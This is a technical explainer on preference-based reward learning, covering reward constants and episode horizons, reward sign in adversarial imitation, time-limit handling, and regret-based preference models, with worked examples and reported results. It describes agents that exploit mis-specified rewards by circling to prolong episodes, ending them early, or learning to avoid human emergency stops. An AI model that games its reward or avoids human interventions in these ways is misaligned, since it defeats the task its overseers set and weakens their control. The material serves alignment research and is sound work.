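A fixed horizon makes experiments fairer, but it doesn't determine the constant, which is irrelevant only while the horizon stays fixed. Suppose the delivery game always runs for 100 steps, with the van parked after it arrives, and the learned reward is 5 too high on every step. A move over plain road gets +4, the arrival gets +55, and each parked step gets +5. A van that arrives in three moves collects 63, then 485 over 97 parked steps, for a total of 548. Circling for all 100 steps collects only 400, so the van still drives to its destination.

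Someone then uses the same reward in the ordinary game, where arrival ends the episode and the operator stops any run after 100 moves. The direct route now earns 63 and circling still earns 400, so the best plan is to keep driving as long as possible. The reward already had this error, but the parked steps had compensated for it.

The fix is to subtract the learned reward for a parked step from the reward for every step. This restores −1 for plain road and +50 for the arrival, and sets parked steps, which act as padding, back to zero. The number to subtract can come from comparisons of equally long segments, provided that some of the segments include parked steps, because these comparisons determine the difference in reward between driving and being parked.

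The opposite error can occur with a robot that is meant to stay upright. Suppose the learned reward is −0.5 for an upright step and −2 for a step on the ground. Over a fixed 100 steps, staying up returns −50, while falling after ten steps returns −185. If the episode ends with the first step on the ground, falling after ten steps returns only −7, and falling immediately gives the highest return. Subtracting the ground reward of −2 from both rewards makes an upright step worth +1.5 and a step on the ground worth 0, so staying up is better again.

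Knox and colleagues describe their padding as one way to fix the horizon, in this case at infinity. They advise researchers who fix it in other ways to explain how doing so biases the set of optimal policies. This advice seems more useful than a general rule against variable horizons, since many real tasks end and a learned reward has to work in them.

### When the sign of the reward decides the outcome

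Most of the experiments on this problem come from adversarial imitation learning, which includes GAIL. In these methods, a classifier called the discriminator estimates the probability D that a step came from the expert. Two common formulas for turning D into a reward are −log(1 − D), which is never negative, and log(D), which is never positive. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) pointed out that with both formulas the reward after termination is zero, so ending an episode lowers the agent's total reward under the first and raises it under the second, whatever the demonstrations show.

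Their example has three states. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. A looping agent goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. The discriminator gives the backward step a D of about 0, because the expert never takes it. The move from 1 to 2 makes up half the steps in both routes, so its D is 1/2. The final step to the goal is half of the expert's steps but a quarter of the agent's, so its D is 2/3. With natural logarithms, the rewards are 0 for the backward step, 0.69 for the move from 1 to 2 and 1.10 for the final step. At a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's route returns 1.78 and the loop returns 2.44, so the agent gets more reward by repeating the expert's first move than by copying the whole route.

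A second experiment shows how much a policy can learn just from when episodes end. Kostrikov and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot, Hopper, with an untrained discriminator that output 0.5 for every step, so every step earned the same positive reward. Since episodes end when the robot falls, it learned to avoid falling and reached about a third of the expert's score without any demonstrations. It outperformed behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to copy the expert's actions.

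Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, tested the effect of the reward's sign on five small grid tasks. In Empty and DoorKey, only reaching the goal ends the episode. The other three can also end in failure. In GoToDoor, for example, opening any of the four doors ends the episode, but only the red one counts as success. The table gives the share of test runs in which the agent completed the task.

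| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always positive | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Always negative | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Same negative reward for every step, no discriminator training | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| Learned absorbing-state reward | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Positive or negative | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

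Agents trained with always-positive rewards failed almost completely and kept going until the time limit. An idealised calculation by Jena and colleagues shows why. Suppose every expert action earns the same positive reward and every other action earns nothing. One step from the goal, the agent can take the last reward and finish, or alternate forever between a wasted step and a rewarded one. Alternating gives a higher return whenever the discount factor is above about 0.62, and discount factors used in practice are almost always close to 1.

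With a constant negative reward, the agent solved Empty perfectly without any demonstrations, because reaching the goal is the only way to end that episode. In GoToDoor, the same reward sent the agent to the nearest door, which was only sometimes red. Such a reward therefore produces the right behaviour only if success is also the quickest way to end the episode.

Kostrikov and colleagues address this by also learning a reward for the absorbing state. They mark that state with an extra input so that the discriminator can learn whether the expert tends to reach it, and the agent keeps receiving the learned reward after the episode ends. If this reward is r_a, finishing adds γr_a / (1 − γ) to the last step's reward. Adding a constant to every reward, including r_a, then does no harm, because the agent receives it whether or not it has finished. A padding reward that can shift is therefore a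 problem only if the agent doesn't receive it too. In their tests, a simulated robot arm that had to reach or push blocks failed completely with the always-positive reward, despite 600 human demonstrations, but learned quickly with the correction.

Jena and colleagues found the correction less reliable when a task could end in several ways. They argue that a single absorbing-state reward cannot distinguish success from failure. Their comparison is not quite fair to the original method, which reuses older data, because they tested their own version, trained only on the current policy's behaviour. Their preferred formula, log(D) − log(1 − D), can take either sign and did best on all five tasks. Kostrikov and colleagues had already criticised this formula because an untrained agent is easy to tell from the expert, which makes early rewards mostly negative and teaches agents to end episodes quickly.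 The two results are compatible because a push towards ending early does little damage in grid tasks that are meant to end, but a lot in tasks such as Hopper, where the agent should keep going.

Researchers still choose the sign of the learned reward to suit the task. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) describes robot manipulation tasks that end on success, where positive learned rewards make agents "stay alive" instead of finishing. The method it builds on subtracts an upper bound on the reward, which makes the reward negative at every step. This works if only success ends the episode, but if dropping the object also ended it, the robot might learn to drop the object.

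In adversarial imitation, the formula for the reward often determines whether it is positive or negative. Comparisons of equally long segments do not determine the sign, so preference learning from them has no built-in tendency to prolong or shorten episodes. Once something else sets the sign, however, the agent has an incentive to prolong episodes if the reward is positive and to shorten them if it is negative, as in adversarial imitation.

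Freire and colleagues tested this with the two diagnostic tasks from the previous section, EarlyTerm+, where every step earns +1, and EarlyTerm−, where every step earns −1. They also ran an implementation of Christiano and colleagues' method 15 times on each task, using the true reward to answer the comparisons. Some runs matched the expert and others did no better than random behaviour. The program compared segments of equal length and took no account of early endings, so all segments tied and the agent kept its randomly initialised reward throughout training. The outcome therefore depended on chance, whereas each version of GAIL had erred in a consistent direction.

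Padding would have distinguished the two tasks. When a segment with two real steps and one padding step is compared with a segment of three real steps, their rewards sum to 2 and 3 in EarlyTerm+, and to −2 and −3 in EarlyTerm−. The summed-reward model therefore predicts that people choose the segment with three real steps 73% of the time in EarlyTerm+ and 27% of the time in EarlyTerm−.

### Time limits while the agent trains

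A correct reward can still produce the wrong behaviour if the training software confuses time limits with endings. Many reinforcement learning algorithms estimate the value of a state from the next reward plus the estimated value of the state after it, which is known as *bootstrapping*. When the task terminates, nothing follows, so the target for the estimate is the last reward alone. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that after a time limit the algorithm should still add the value of the last state, unless the limit is part of the task:

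target = r if the task terminated

target = r + γ · V(s′) otherwise, including at a time limit

Here r is the last reward, s′ is the state that follows and V is the estimated value. Suppose the operator halts the van after a move over plain road that leaves it two moves from its destination. Without discounting, the correct target is −1 + 49 = 48. Software that treats the halt as an ending uses −1. The same cell may appear in the middle of another episode, where the software adds the value of what follows, so the estimate settles between the two targets.

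Such mistakes bias value estimates towards zero. If ordinary steps have positive rewards, the agent undervalues long runs. If they have negative rewards, reaching the time limit seems to cancel the remaining penalties, so the agent undervalues finishing.

Pardo and colleagues show the difference on a small grid with one goal worth 50 and another worth 20, where each move has a reward of -1 and every episode stops after three steps. An agent that treated the limit as an ending, and was not given the time left, always headed for the nearest goal, even when it had too few steps to get there. When it was given the time left, it stayed put if neither goal was within reach. An agent that added the last state's value at the cut-off learned to go for the goal worth 50, which is the best plan if the real task has no limit. The correction also helped greatly on Hopper, where a robot trained in 200-step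 episodes could then hop for at least a million steps.

They distinguish this from a task that actually lasts a fixed time, where the agent should observe the time left. A Hopper agent that observed the time left learned to dive forward just before the end to gain distance, which makes sense in a timed contest but not for a robot that has to keep going. The same distinction applies to fixed-horizon versions of tasks used for preference learning. If the 100 steps are only a convenience for training, the value estimates should include the reward expected after them.

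When a person ends an episode, the ending itself can act as a penalty. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) studies robots that learn from an expert who can press an emergency stop. In one run, the stop carried no reward or penalty, but the software recorded it as a termination. This cut off all the reward that would have followed, so the policy still learned to avoid interventions above all else, and its success rate collapsed. The solution was to record the stop as a truncation and keep using the value of the next state.

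The summed-reward model does not use these values to predict preferences, so mislabelling a time limit affects it only if the error changes the number of steps in a segment. Preference models that also credit a segment for where it ends are more vulnerable to this error. If the operator halts the run when the van is two moves from its destination, such a model should add 49 to the segment's sum, but it adds nothing if the data record the halt as an episode ending.

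## Start states, end states and three quantities a person might compare

The summed-reward model leaves out where a clip starts and ends, but people can see both and may take them into account. Two other preference models allow for this by adding state values to the comparison.

### Three ways to score a segment

Let V(start) and V(end) be the state values of a segment's first and last states. The three quantities are:

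partial return = sum of reward over the segment

bootstrapped return = partial return + V(end)

regret = V(start) − [partial return + V(end)]

*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) proposed that people compare bootstrapped returns, which add the reward collected in a segment to the return expected from its end state. Knox and colleagues proposed regret, which is the return the agent could have expected at the start, minus both the reward it collected and the return it can still expect at the end. Either quantity can replace the partial return in the logistic formula, but the sign is flipped for regret because lower regret is better.

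Suppose every step earns −1 and the game ends at the goal, with no bonus for arriving. A state's value is then the negative of the number of steps to the goal. Segment A starts two steps from the goal and takes two steps away from it. Segment B starts ten steps from the goal and takes two steps towards it.

| | Segment A | Segment B |
|---|---|---|
| V(start) | −2 | −10 |
| Partial return | −2 | −2 |
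| V(end) | −4 | −8 |
| Bootstrapped return | −6 | −10 |
| Regret | 4 | 0 |

The summed-reward model predicts a tie. If people compare bootstrapped returns, they choose A 98% of the time, because A still ends closer to the goal. If they compare regret, they choose B 98% of the time, because B made no mistakes and A made two. Either choice is sensible, depending on whether people are judging the situation or the driving. Knox and colleagues open their paper with a similar pair and suspect that most readers will prefer the segment that heads for the goal.

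### Where the regret formula comes from

Regret is a sum over single steps. If each action has a predictable result, the regret of one step is the value of the state before it, minus the reward and the value of the state after it. The first step of segment A has a regret of −2 − (−1 − 3) = 2, since the agent wastes one move and needs another to undo it. For a segment of two steps through states s0, s1 and s2, with rewards r0 and r1, the sum is

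[V(s0) − r0 − V(s1)] + [V(s1) − r1 − V(s2)] = V(s0) − [r0 + r1 + V(s2)]

V(s1) is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. In a longer segment, every intermediate value cancels the same way, leaving only the values of the start and end states and the rewards between them.

When actions can have random results, Knox and colleagues use a more general form. Let Q(s, a) be the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. The *optimal advantage* of the action is Q(s, a) − V(s), which is zero for an optimal action and negative for any other. The regret of a segment is the sum of its optimal advantages with the sign reversed:

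regret = Σ [V(s) − Q(s, a)]

If results are predictable, Q(s, a) equals the reward plus the value of the next state, and the two formulas agree. A discount factor γ multiplies the regret of step t, counting from zero, by γ^t.

### What shared starts and shared ends remove

Bootstrapped return and regret rank segments A and B differently because the segments start in different places. Suppose A started ten moves from the goal, as B does, and moved two steps away. Its partial return would still be −2, but its bootstrapped return would be −14 and its regret would be 4. B has a bootstrapped return of −10 and a regret of 0, so B would be better by 4 on both quantities.

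Regret and bootstrapped return always predict the same preferences when the starts are aligned and results are predictable. V(start) is then the same number in both regrets, so it cancels when the formula subtracts one from the other, leaving only the difference in bootstrapped return, as *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* also shows. With aligned starts, the designer therefore doesn't have to choose between the two models, but also can't tell from people's answers which one they follow.

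Similarly, if both segments end in the same state, V(end) cancels and the bootstrapped return gives the same prediction as the partial return. The same is true if both segments end in terminal states, even different ones, because both ends then have a value of zero.

| Pair of segments, with predictable results | Quantities that must agree |
|---|---|
| Different starts, different ends | None |
| Same start, different ends | Bootstrapped return and regret |
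| Different starts, same end | Partial return and bootstrapped return |
| Same start, same end | All three |

The last row includes two complete episodes that start in the same cell. The van's direct route returns 48 and its five-move detour returns 46, and their regrets are 0 and 2. The returns and the regrets both differ by 2, so the regret model reduces to the summed-reward model for such pairs.

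### A clip that stops before the crash

The difference between the models matters most when a clip stops just before something important. Knox and colleagues illustrate this with two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car starts out safe but is heading for a crash when the clip ends. In the second, it starts out in danger of crashing and escapes with a scrape.

Suppose a crash has a reward of −50, a scrape has a reward of −1 and everything else has a reward of 0. The first clip has a partial return of 0 and the second −1, so the summed-reward model predicts that people choose the first clip 73% of the time, even though its car is about to crash. If the crash is unavoidable by the last frame, V(end) is −50 in the first clip and 0 in the second, so the bootstrapped returns are −50 and −1. The regrets are 50 and 0, assuming that nobody could have driven the second car better.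 The bootstrapped-return and regret models both predict that people almost always choose the second clip.

Knox and colleagues attribute part of the second clip's appeal to a large rise in its state value. The size of that rise depends on how well the car is assumed to be driven. Under the best policy, the car in danger was certain to escape with only a scrape, so its state value rises by only 1. An average driver would probably have crashed, so a viewer who assumes an average driver would see a much larger rise. In either case, most of the difference between the clips comes from the first car's loss of 50.

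### Lucky outcomes and good decisions

Luck affects regret differently from the other two quantities. In an example from Knox and colleagues, an agent can take a safe option worth 0 or a gamble that wins a prize half the time and loses 10 the other half. Either choice ends the episode. The agent should gamble if the prize is 11, because the gamble is then worth 0.5 on average, but should take the safe option if the prize is 9, which lowers the gamble's average to −0.5.

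| Segment | Partial return | Regret, prize of 11 | Regret, prize of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambled and won | 11 or 9 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Gambled and lost | −10 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Played safe | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Someone who always prefers the larger sum ranks winning first, playing safe second and losing last, whether the prize is 9 or 11, so their answers cannot show whether the gamble is worth taking. The bootstrapped return gives the same ranking, because all three segments end the episode and V(end) is zero. Someone who always prefers lower regret ranks both outcomes of the gamble above playing safe when the prize is 11, and below it when the prize is 9.

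If people answer with the noise that the summed-reward model assumes, their answers contain some information about the size of the prize, but too little to detect in any realistic dataset. They prefer the safe option to a win 17 times in a million when the prize is 11, and 123 times in a million when it is 9.

The simpler regret formula, which uses V(start) and V(end), also favours lucky outcomes. With a prize of 11, it gives the winning gamble a regret of 0.5 − 11 = −10.5 and the losing gamble a regret of 10.5. The general formula removes the effect of luck by using Q(s, a), the average over possible outcomes, instead of the actual outcome. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* treats the simpler formula, with its sign reversed, as a separate preference model called *change in expected return*.

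Knox and colleagues used five-by-five grids to test the effect of luck. A safe exit gave a reward of 50, and each risky exit gave one of two rewards with equal probability. They tested ten maps for each pair of rewards, with 3,000 comparisons per map. The preference models generated the answers, with or without noise. The table shows the number of maps on which the learned reward led to near-optimal behaviour.

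| Risky exit pays | Average | Regret, with or without noise | Summed reward, no noise | Summed reward, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or −50 | −24.5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 or −1 | 49.5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1,000 or −50 | 475 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 or −1,000 | −450 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The summed-reward model failed where the agent had to weigh a large win against a loss, or the reverse. Its answers show that a win of 1,000 beats the safe exit and a loss of 50 does not, but they barely show how much larger the win is, because a lead of 50 and a lead of 950 both make the preference practically certain.

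Longer segments could provide some of this information in a task that lets the agent gamble repeatedly. Marklund and Van Roy point out that a long enough trajectory contains wins and losses in their true proportions, so it can represent the gamble. In the example above, a segment with one win and one loss sums to 1 if the prize is 11 and to −1 if it is 9, while two safe choices sum to 0. Even noiseless answers comparing these segments would then show whether to gamble.

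Regret's advantage here depends on people ignoring luck. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on their training and how the interface presents the question. The two kinds of judgement also complement each other. As *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* notes, summed reward shows that winning a lottery is better than losing it, while regret shows that buying the ticket was a mistake.

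### Why regret can reveal the optimal policy

Knox and colleagues prove that the regret model is identifiable. The proof uses the fact that a segment's regret is never below zero, and is zero only if every action in the segment is optimal. With unlimited comparisons of every possible pair, the zero-regret segments are therefore the ones that never lose more than half of their comparisons against any other segment. Together, these segments contain every optimal action and no suboptimal ones, so they determine which actions are optimal in each state and therefore the optimal policies.

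Any learned reward function that reproduces all the preference probabilities must rank the segments in the same order as the true reward, so it has the same group at the top and the same optimal policies. The two rewards may still differ in other ways.

The argument works for segments of any length, with or without noise in the answers, as long as the segment with lower regret is preferred more than half the time and equal regrets produce a tie. It also works when the learner does not know the discount factor. A summed-reward model cannot recover the discount factor from single-step segments, because nothing in a single step is delayed, but the regret of a single step depends on it through the value of what comes later. Comparisons with aligned starts are also enough for the proof, since every state has at least one zero-regret segment starting from it.

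Adding a constant to every reward usually changes regret preferences in a variable-horizon task, because it changes what the agent gains or loses by finishing. Suppose an agent is one move from the goal, the discount factor is 0.9 and every move earns the same reward. In one single-step segment the agent reaches the goal, and in another it turns away. The two segments have equal partial returns whatever the reward is, but their regrets can differ.

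| Reward per move | Regret of arriving | Regret of turning away | People prefer arriving |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 1.71 | 85% |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0.86 | 70% |
| +1 | 9 | 0 | 0.01% |

With a reward of −1 per move, turning away means three more moves instead of one, which lowers the discounted return by 1.71. With +1 per move, the agent can collect a discounted total of 10 by never finishing, so arriving lowers the return by 9. The percentages show both the sign of the reward and its size. This is why the regret model worked almost perfectly on the delivery-van task without any padded pairs, while the summed-reward model failed. In a fixed-horizon task, a shift raises V(start) and the sum plus V(end) by the same amount, so regret stays the same, as it should, because the best behaviour hasn't changed.

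The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and a judge who follows regret exactly. It guarantees the right policies only in the environment where the comparisons were made.

### A comparison on 100 maps

The main experiment by Knox and colleagues on random delivery maps shows how much this matters with limited data. The 100 maps differed in size, layout and rewards, and each segment began in a random cell and took three random actions. The researchers used each of the two preference models to label the same pairs of segments, then trained each model on its own labels. The table gives the number of maps on which the resulting policy was near-optimal (a normalised return above 0.9).

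| Comparisons | 3 | 10 | 30 | 100 | 300 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | 51 | 66 | 83 | 90 | 97 | 95 | 96 |
| Summed reward | 41 | 52 | 73 | 80 | 86 | 90 | 91 |

Regret led at every size of dataset, whether or not the answers were noisy. The lead was statistically significant at the 5% level in 12 of the 14 combinations of size and noise, all except the two with only three comparisons. Summed reward still did better on some maps, though. With ten comparisons, regret alone won on 26 maps and summed reward alone won on 12.

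The result shows that answers based on regret are more informative, but the comparison is unequal because the simulated judge must already have solved the game to calculate regret, and each answer reveals a little of that solution. The summed-reward judge only adds up three numbers. The experiment therefore measures what a designer would gain if people could judge by regret. It doesn't test whether they do, although the answers Knox and colleagues collected from people fit regret better than summed reward.

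### What regret demands of the judge and the algorithm

One objection is that people often don't know the best behaviour, so they can't measure how far a segment falls short of it. Knox and colleagues accept that the assumption that people know the best behaviour is weaker when they have less expertise, but reply that learning from demonstrations commonly relies on a similar assumption, that demonstrators act optimally or nearly so. They also designed the delivery game so that bad driving is easy to spot but the best route is hard to find, which tested the model under imperfect conditions.

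People don't have to calculate regret explicitly. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* suggests that doing so can tire them, and proposes training them to judge regret by intuition instead.

The other difficulty is computation. The summed-reward model needs only the rewards in the two segments, while the regret model needs the best achievable return from each state. That return changes whenever the learner adjusts a reward, so an exact calculation would mean solving the whole task again each time.

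Knox and colleagues avoid this with *successor features*, which describe a policy's behaviour separately from the reward it earns. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as plain-road moves, brick moves and arrivals. For each policy in a fixed collection, the algorithm calculates once how often each feature will occur from each state. It can then find the policy's return under any set of weights by multiplying each count by its weight and adding the results. The highest return in the collection is used to estimate the state's value.

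Suppose the collection holds two routes from a cell. The short one has one plain-road move, three brick moves and an arrival, and the long one has six plain-road moves and an arrival. Under the true rewards they return 43 and 44, so the estimated state value is 44, the higher of the two. If the learner tries a reward of −1.5 for brick instead of −2, the short route returns 44.5, which becomes the new estimate. The update takes two short sums and no new planning. In practice the algorithm uses a smooth version of the maximum so that it can use gradient descent.

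The estimate can never exceed the true value, because no policy in the collection can beat the best possible one, and its accuracy depends on which policies the collection contains. For the delivery game, Knox and colleagues drew random reward functions and kept the optimal policy of each until 300 draws in a row had produced no new policy. They removed any policy that was also optimal for the true rewards, so that the collection did not already contain the answer, and obtained 70 reward functions in all. Learning was still slower than with summed reward. The loss also spiked repeatedly during training, so they kept the weights with the lowest loss rather than the final ones.

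They do not consider the extra computation a reason to stay with summed reward. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from demonstrations, also began with algorithms that had to solve a task repeatedly, and researchers have since found ways to scale it up. This precedent is encouraging, but it doesn't show that successor features will work for a robot with cameras, where nobody can list the relevant features in advance.

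### Learning a policy without a reward

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, avoid the problem by not calculating values at all. They use maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, in which the agent earns a bonus for keeping its choices varied. A number α sets the size of the bonus. In this framework, the best policy π chooses each action with probability

π(a | s) = e^(A(s, a) / α)

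where A is the optimal advantage, calculated with the bonus included. Taking logarithms gives A(s, a) = α · ln π(a | s). Regret is a sum of advantages with the sign reversed, so the learner can replace every advantage in the regret model with the logarithm of a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(Σ γ^t · α · ln π(a | s) over A − Σ γ^t · α · ln π(a | s) over B)

The only remaining unknown is the policy. Suppose α and γ are both 1, and the current policy moves right with probability 0.8 and left with probability 0.2 in every cell. Two moves right then have a probability of 0.64 and two moves left have a probability of 0.04. The ratio is 16 to 1, so the model predicts that people prefer the segment with two moves right 94% of the time. If people prefer it more often than that, training raises the policy's probability of moving right. This training is ordinary supervised learning, with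 no reward function, value function or trial and error.

Because the probabilities of all actions in a state must add up to 1, their logarithms also can't all shift by the same constant, so the learner needs no normalisation. Hejna and colleagues prove that the method recovers the optimal policy when it has unlimited answers from a judge who follows regret. With limited data, many policies can fit the answers equally well, and some favour actions that never appear in the data. To discourage this, the researchers first train the policy to imitate the recorded behaviour, then give the rejected segment less weight in the formula.

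They tested the method on six simulated robot-arm tasks, using 64-step segments from policies that succeeded about half the time. The main baseline learned a reward with the summed-reward model and then trained a policy on it. With the robot's readings as input and every possible comparison between 2,500 segments as data, the new method succeeded more often on all six tasks, for example 80% against 71% at picking an object from a bin. With camera images and only one comparison for every two segments, the methods performed about equally, but the new method trained in 10.2 hours instead of 16.5 and used less than a quarter of the parameters.

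A fully trained agent, rather than people, supplied the answers by estimating regret. The new method assumes that answers are based on regret, so the results show that learning from regret can scale beyond small grids if the answers do reflect it. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) builds on the method, citing the difficulty of the reinforcement learning stage and doubts that people judge by reward.

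### When the judge is wrong about the world

Marklund and Van Roy object to regret because it treats people's beliefs as correct. They point out that one reason to build AI systems is to make good decisions where people cannot. In their example, a person wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly. One clip shows the robot stepping left once, away from the treasure, and another shows it taking two steps towards the treasure. The person prefers the first clip because they wrongly believe that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, beside the treasure.

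A learner that uses the regret model and is given the real grid assumes that the person knows the grid too, so it can explain the answer only by inferring that the person wants the robot at the left edge. A learner that uses the bootstrapped return fits two separate functions to the answers, the reward r for each step and the future return V that the person expects from each state. It can therefore explain the answer by giving the left edge a high V and leaving the reward at the treasure. V is the person's own expectation, which may be wrong, rather than the return under the best policy.

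Comparisons can separate r from V because r counts at every step and V only at the last. When two segments end in the same state, V cancels and the judge's answer depends only on r. Marklund and Van Roy tested this on a five-by-five grid with two simulated judges who had the same goal, one of whom believed in the wrap-around. The learner recovered nearly the same reward from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons of three-step segments, which is a lot for 25 cells, but the researchers had made the test harder by removing pairs that ended in the same state. Learning was slower when the judge's expectations differed more between states, and faster when all segments ended in the same state.

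Shared starts make the separation harder. Without discounting, potential shaping changes a segment's sum by Φ(end) − Φ(start), and V can absorb Φ(end). When both segments start in the same state, the Φ(start) terms cancel in the comparison, so the person's reward and a shaped version of it fit the answers equally well. The shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged if it respects terminal states, but the learned rewards may no longer describe what the person wants at each step.

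Marklund and Van Roy also compare what happens when the learner's model does not match how people choose. The table shows whether a learner that knows the real environment recovers a suitable reward from unlimited choices.

| The person compares | Learner assumes summed reward | Learner assumes regret | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial returns | Yes | No | Yes |
| Regrets, with correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
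| Regrets, with false beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped returns | No | No | Yes |

The bootstrapped model handles the first row because it reduces to the summed-reward model when V is zero everywhere. The regret model fails there, as a small example shows. In a good state, staying gives a slightly negative reward and leaving gives zero reward, but leaving leads to a bad state where every step gives a reward of -1. Someone who compares single steps by their reward slightly prefers leaving. Under the regret model, this preference implies that leaving is the better decision, so the agent goes to the bad state.

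In the last row, the summed-reward model can give an action too high a reward because the action leads to a good state. If one action earns 0 and leads to a state worth 1, and another earns 0.5 and leads to a state worth −1, people will usually prefer the first. The learned reward may then be higher for the first action, depending on how often that pair appears in the training data.

The third row shows that the bootstrapped return separates goals from beliefs only if people add up what happened and what they expect to happen next. If they judge the quality of decisions using false beliefs about the world, none of the three models recovers their goals.

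The result also assumes that behaviour never ends, and it recovers the reward only up to a constant. The unknown constant is harmless in an endless task but not in the delivery game. Learning V separately does not determine it, because a constant added to every reward cancels between segments of equal length and requires no change to V. The regret model avoids this problem because it calculates V from the rewards, so any change to the rewards changes V too. The bootstrapped model can tolerate false beliefs because its V is free to differ from the one the rewards imply, but this freedom also leaves the constant undetermined.

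Padded pairs can still provide it, because both segments end with the task finished, so V cancels. The learner must also fix the value of being finished at zero. Otherwise it could add 50 to the reward for arriving and subtract 50 from the value of having arrived without changing any prediction.

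## Regret-based judgements fitted with a summed-reward model

Most systems that learn from comparisons use the summed-reward model, regardless of what people are comparing. If people judge by regret, the algorithm still finds a function that fits their answers, but that function isn't a reward. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox and colleagues show that it approximates the optimal advantage function and examine what happens when an agent trains on it.

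### What the algorithm learns

The summed-reward and regret models have the same form. Each gives every step a score g, adds up the scores in a segment and compares the totals:

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(Σ g over A − Σ g over B)

The function g is the reward if people judge by summed reward, and the optimal advantage if they judge by regret, because a segment's regret is the negative sum of its optimal advantages. The fitting procedure uses only segments and answers, so it runs identically in both cases. When the answers are based on regret, it approximates the optimal advantage, which the software then gives the agent as a reward.

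Suppose cell Y is one move from the van's destination and cell X is two moves away, with plain road between them. The state value of Y is 50 and that of X is 49.

| Move | True reward | Optimal advantage |
|---|---|---|
| X to Y | −1 | −1 + 50 − 49 = 0 |
| Y to destination | +50 | 50 − 50 = 0 |
| Y back to X | −1 | −1 + 49 − 50 = −2 |

The +50 for arriving has disappeared, because a van at Y could already count on it.

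### Why exact advantages would be harmless

An agent that treats exact optimal advantages as rewards still learns an optimal policy. No advantage is above 0, so no return can be above 0. Every state also has at least one action with an advantage of 0, and an agent that always takes such an action gets a return of 0. The best return from every state is therefore 0, so an action's long-term value equals its advantage. The best actions are those with an advantage of 0, which are the optimal actions under the true reward.

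The discount factor has no effect on this result, because it only multiplies future values that are all 0. The advantages are also an example of potential shaping, with each state's Φ set to its state value. Andrew Ng and colleagues recommended this choice in 1999 because the immediate reward then identifies the best action, which leaves the agent little to learn.

Knox and colleagues measured the benefit on 100 random delivery maps with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action by trial and error. Q-learning learned fastest from exact advantages, more slowly from advantages estimated from 100,000 noiseless comparisons, and slowest from the true reward. They suggest this could explain why the summed-reward model has worked so well in practice even though it describes people's preferences poorly.

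### How errors create loops worth repeating

A fitted function is only an approximation. Adding a constant to every step's score doesn't change comparisons of equally long segments, so the best score in a state need not be 0. With limited data, the best score also varies from state to state.

Errors matter most when the agent can revisit a state. In the example, the van can drive from X to Y and back any number of times.

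| | Exact scores | All scores 0.5 too low | All scores 1.5 too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| X to Y | 0 | −0.5 | +1.5 |
| Y back to X | −2 | −2.5 | −0.5 |
| Y to destination | 0 | −0.5 | +1.5 |
| Total for one loop | −2 | −3 | +1 |
| From X straight to the destination | 0 | −1 | +3 |
| One loop, then to the destination | −2 | −4 | +4 |

When the scores are 1.5 too high, every loop adds 1 to the return, so an undiscounted agent never finishes. At Y, it still scores arriving above turning back by the correct margin of 2, but it plans to collect the arrival's score later and keeps circling.

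This loop's total becomes positive once the shift is just over 1 per step, the same as under the true reward. In an undiscounted, deterministic task, the advantages around any loop have the same sum as the rewards, because the state values cancel when the agent returns to its starting point. Mistaking advantages for rewards therefore doesn't change how large an error in the constant would make a loop worthwhile.

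A fit that starts from zero can easily produce a positive loop. Suppose a sheep stands next to Y, and the comparisons imply that hitting it is 10 worse than the best move. The four scores should be 0, −2, 0 and −10. If the algorithm keeps one score per move, gradient descent leaves their average at 0, as it did with plain road and brick, so it learns +3, +1, +3 and −7. The differences between the scores are all correct, but the low score for hitting the sheep has raised the other three, so the loop now gains 4.

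A negative loop can make an agent quit a task that should continue. Suppose the van earns +1 per move for patrolling between X and Y forever, and can also leave through an exit at Y. Leaving gives up a huge amount of reward, but it is hard to tell how much from comparisons, because a gap of 5 already makes people's choice 99% certain. If the fit scores leaving at −5 and each patrol move at −0.2, then 25 patrol moves add up to the same score as leaving. Patrolling longer only lowers the total, so an undiscounted agent leaves as soon as it can.

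### The test on small maps

Knox and colleagues compared two ways of using the learned function. One agent treated it as a reward and planned for the highest total. The other acted *greedily*, taking the highest-scoring action in each state without looking ahead. They predicted which agent would do better from the highest total of any loop:

| Highest loop total | Tasks that should end | Tasks that should continue |
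|---|---|---|
| Positive | Greedy agent | Agent that treats the scores as reward |
| Negative | Agent that treats the scores as reward | Greedy agent |

The greedy agent can also make mistakes, since a wrong score in one state may send it round in circles. If the scores around that loop add up to a negative number, they push the other agent to finish, which helps it in a task that should end.

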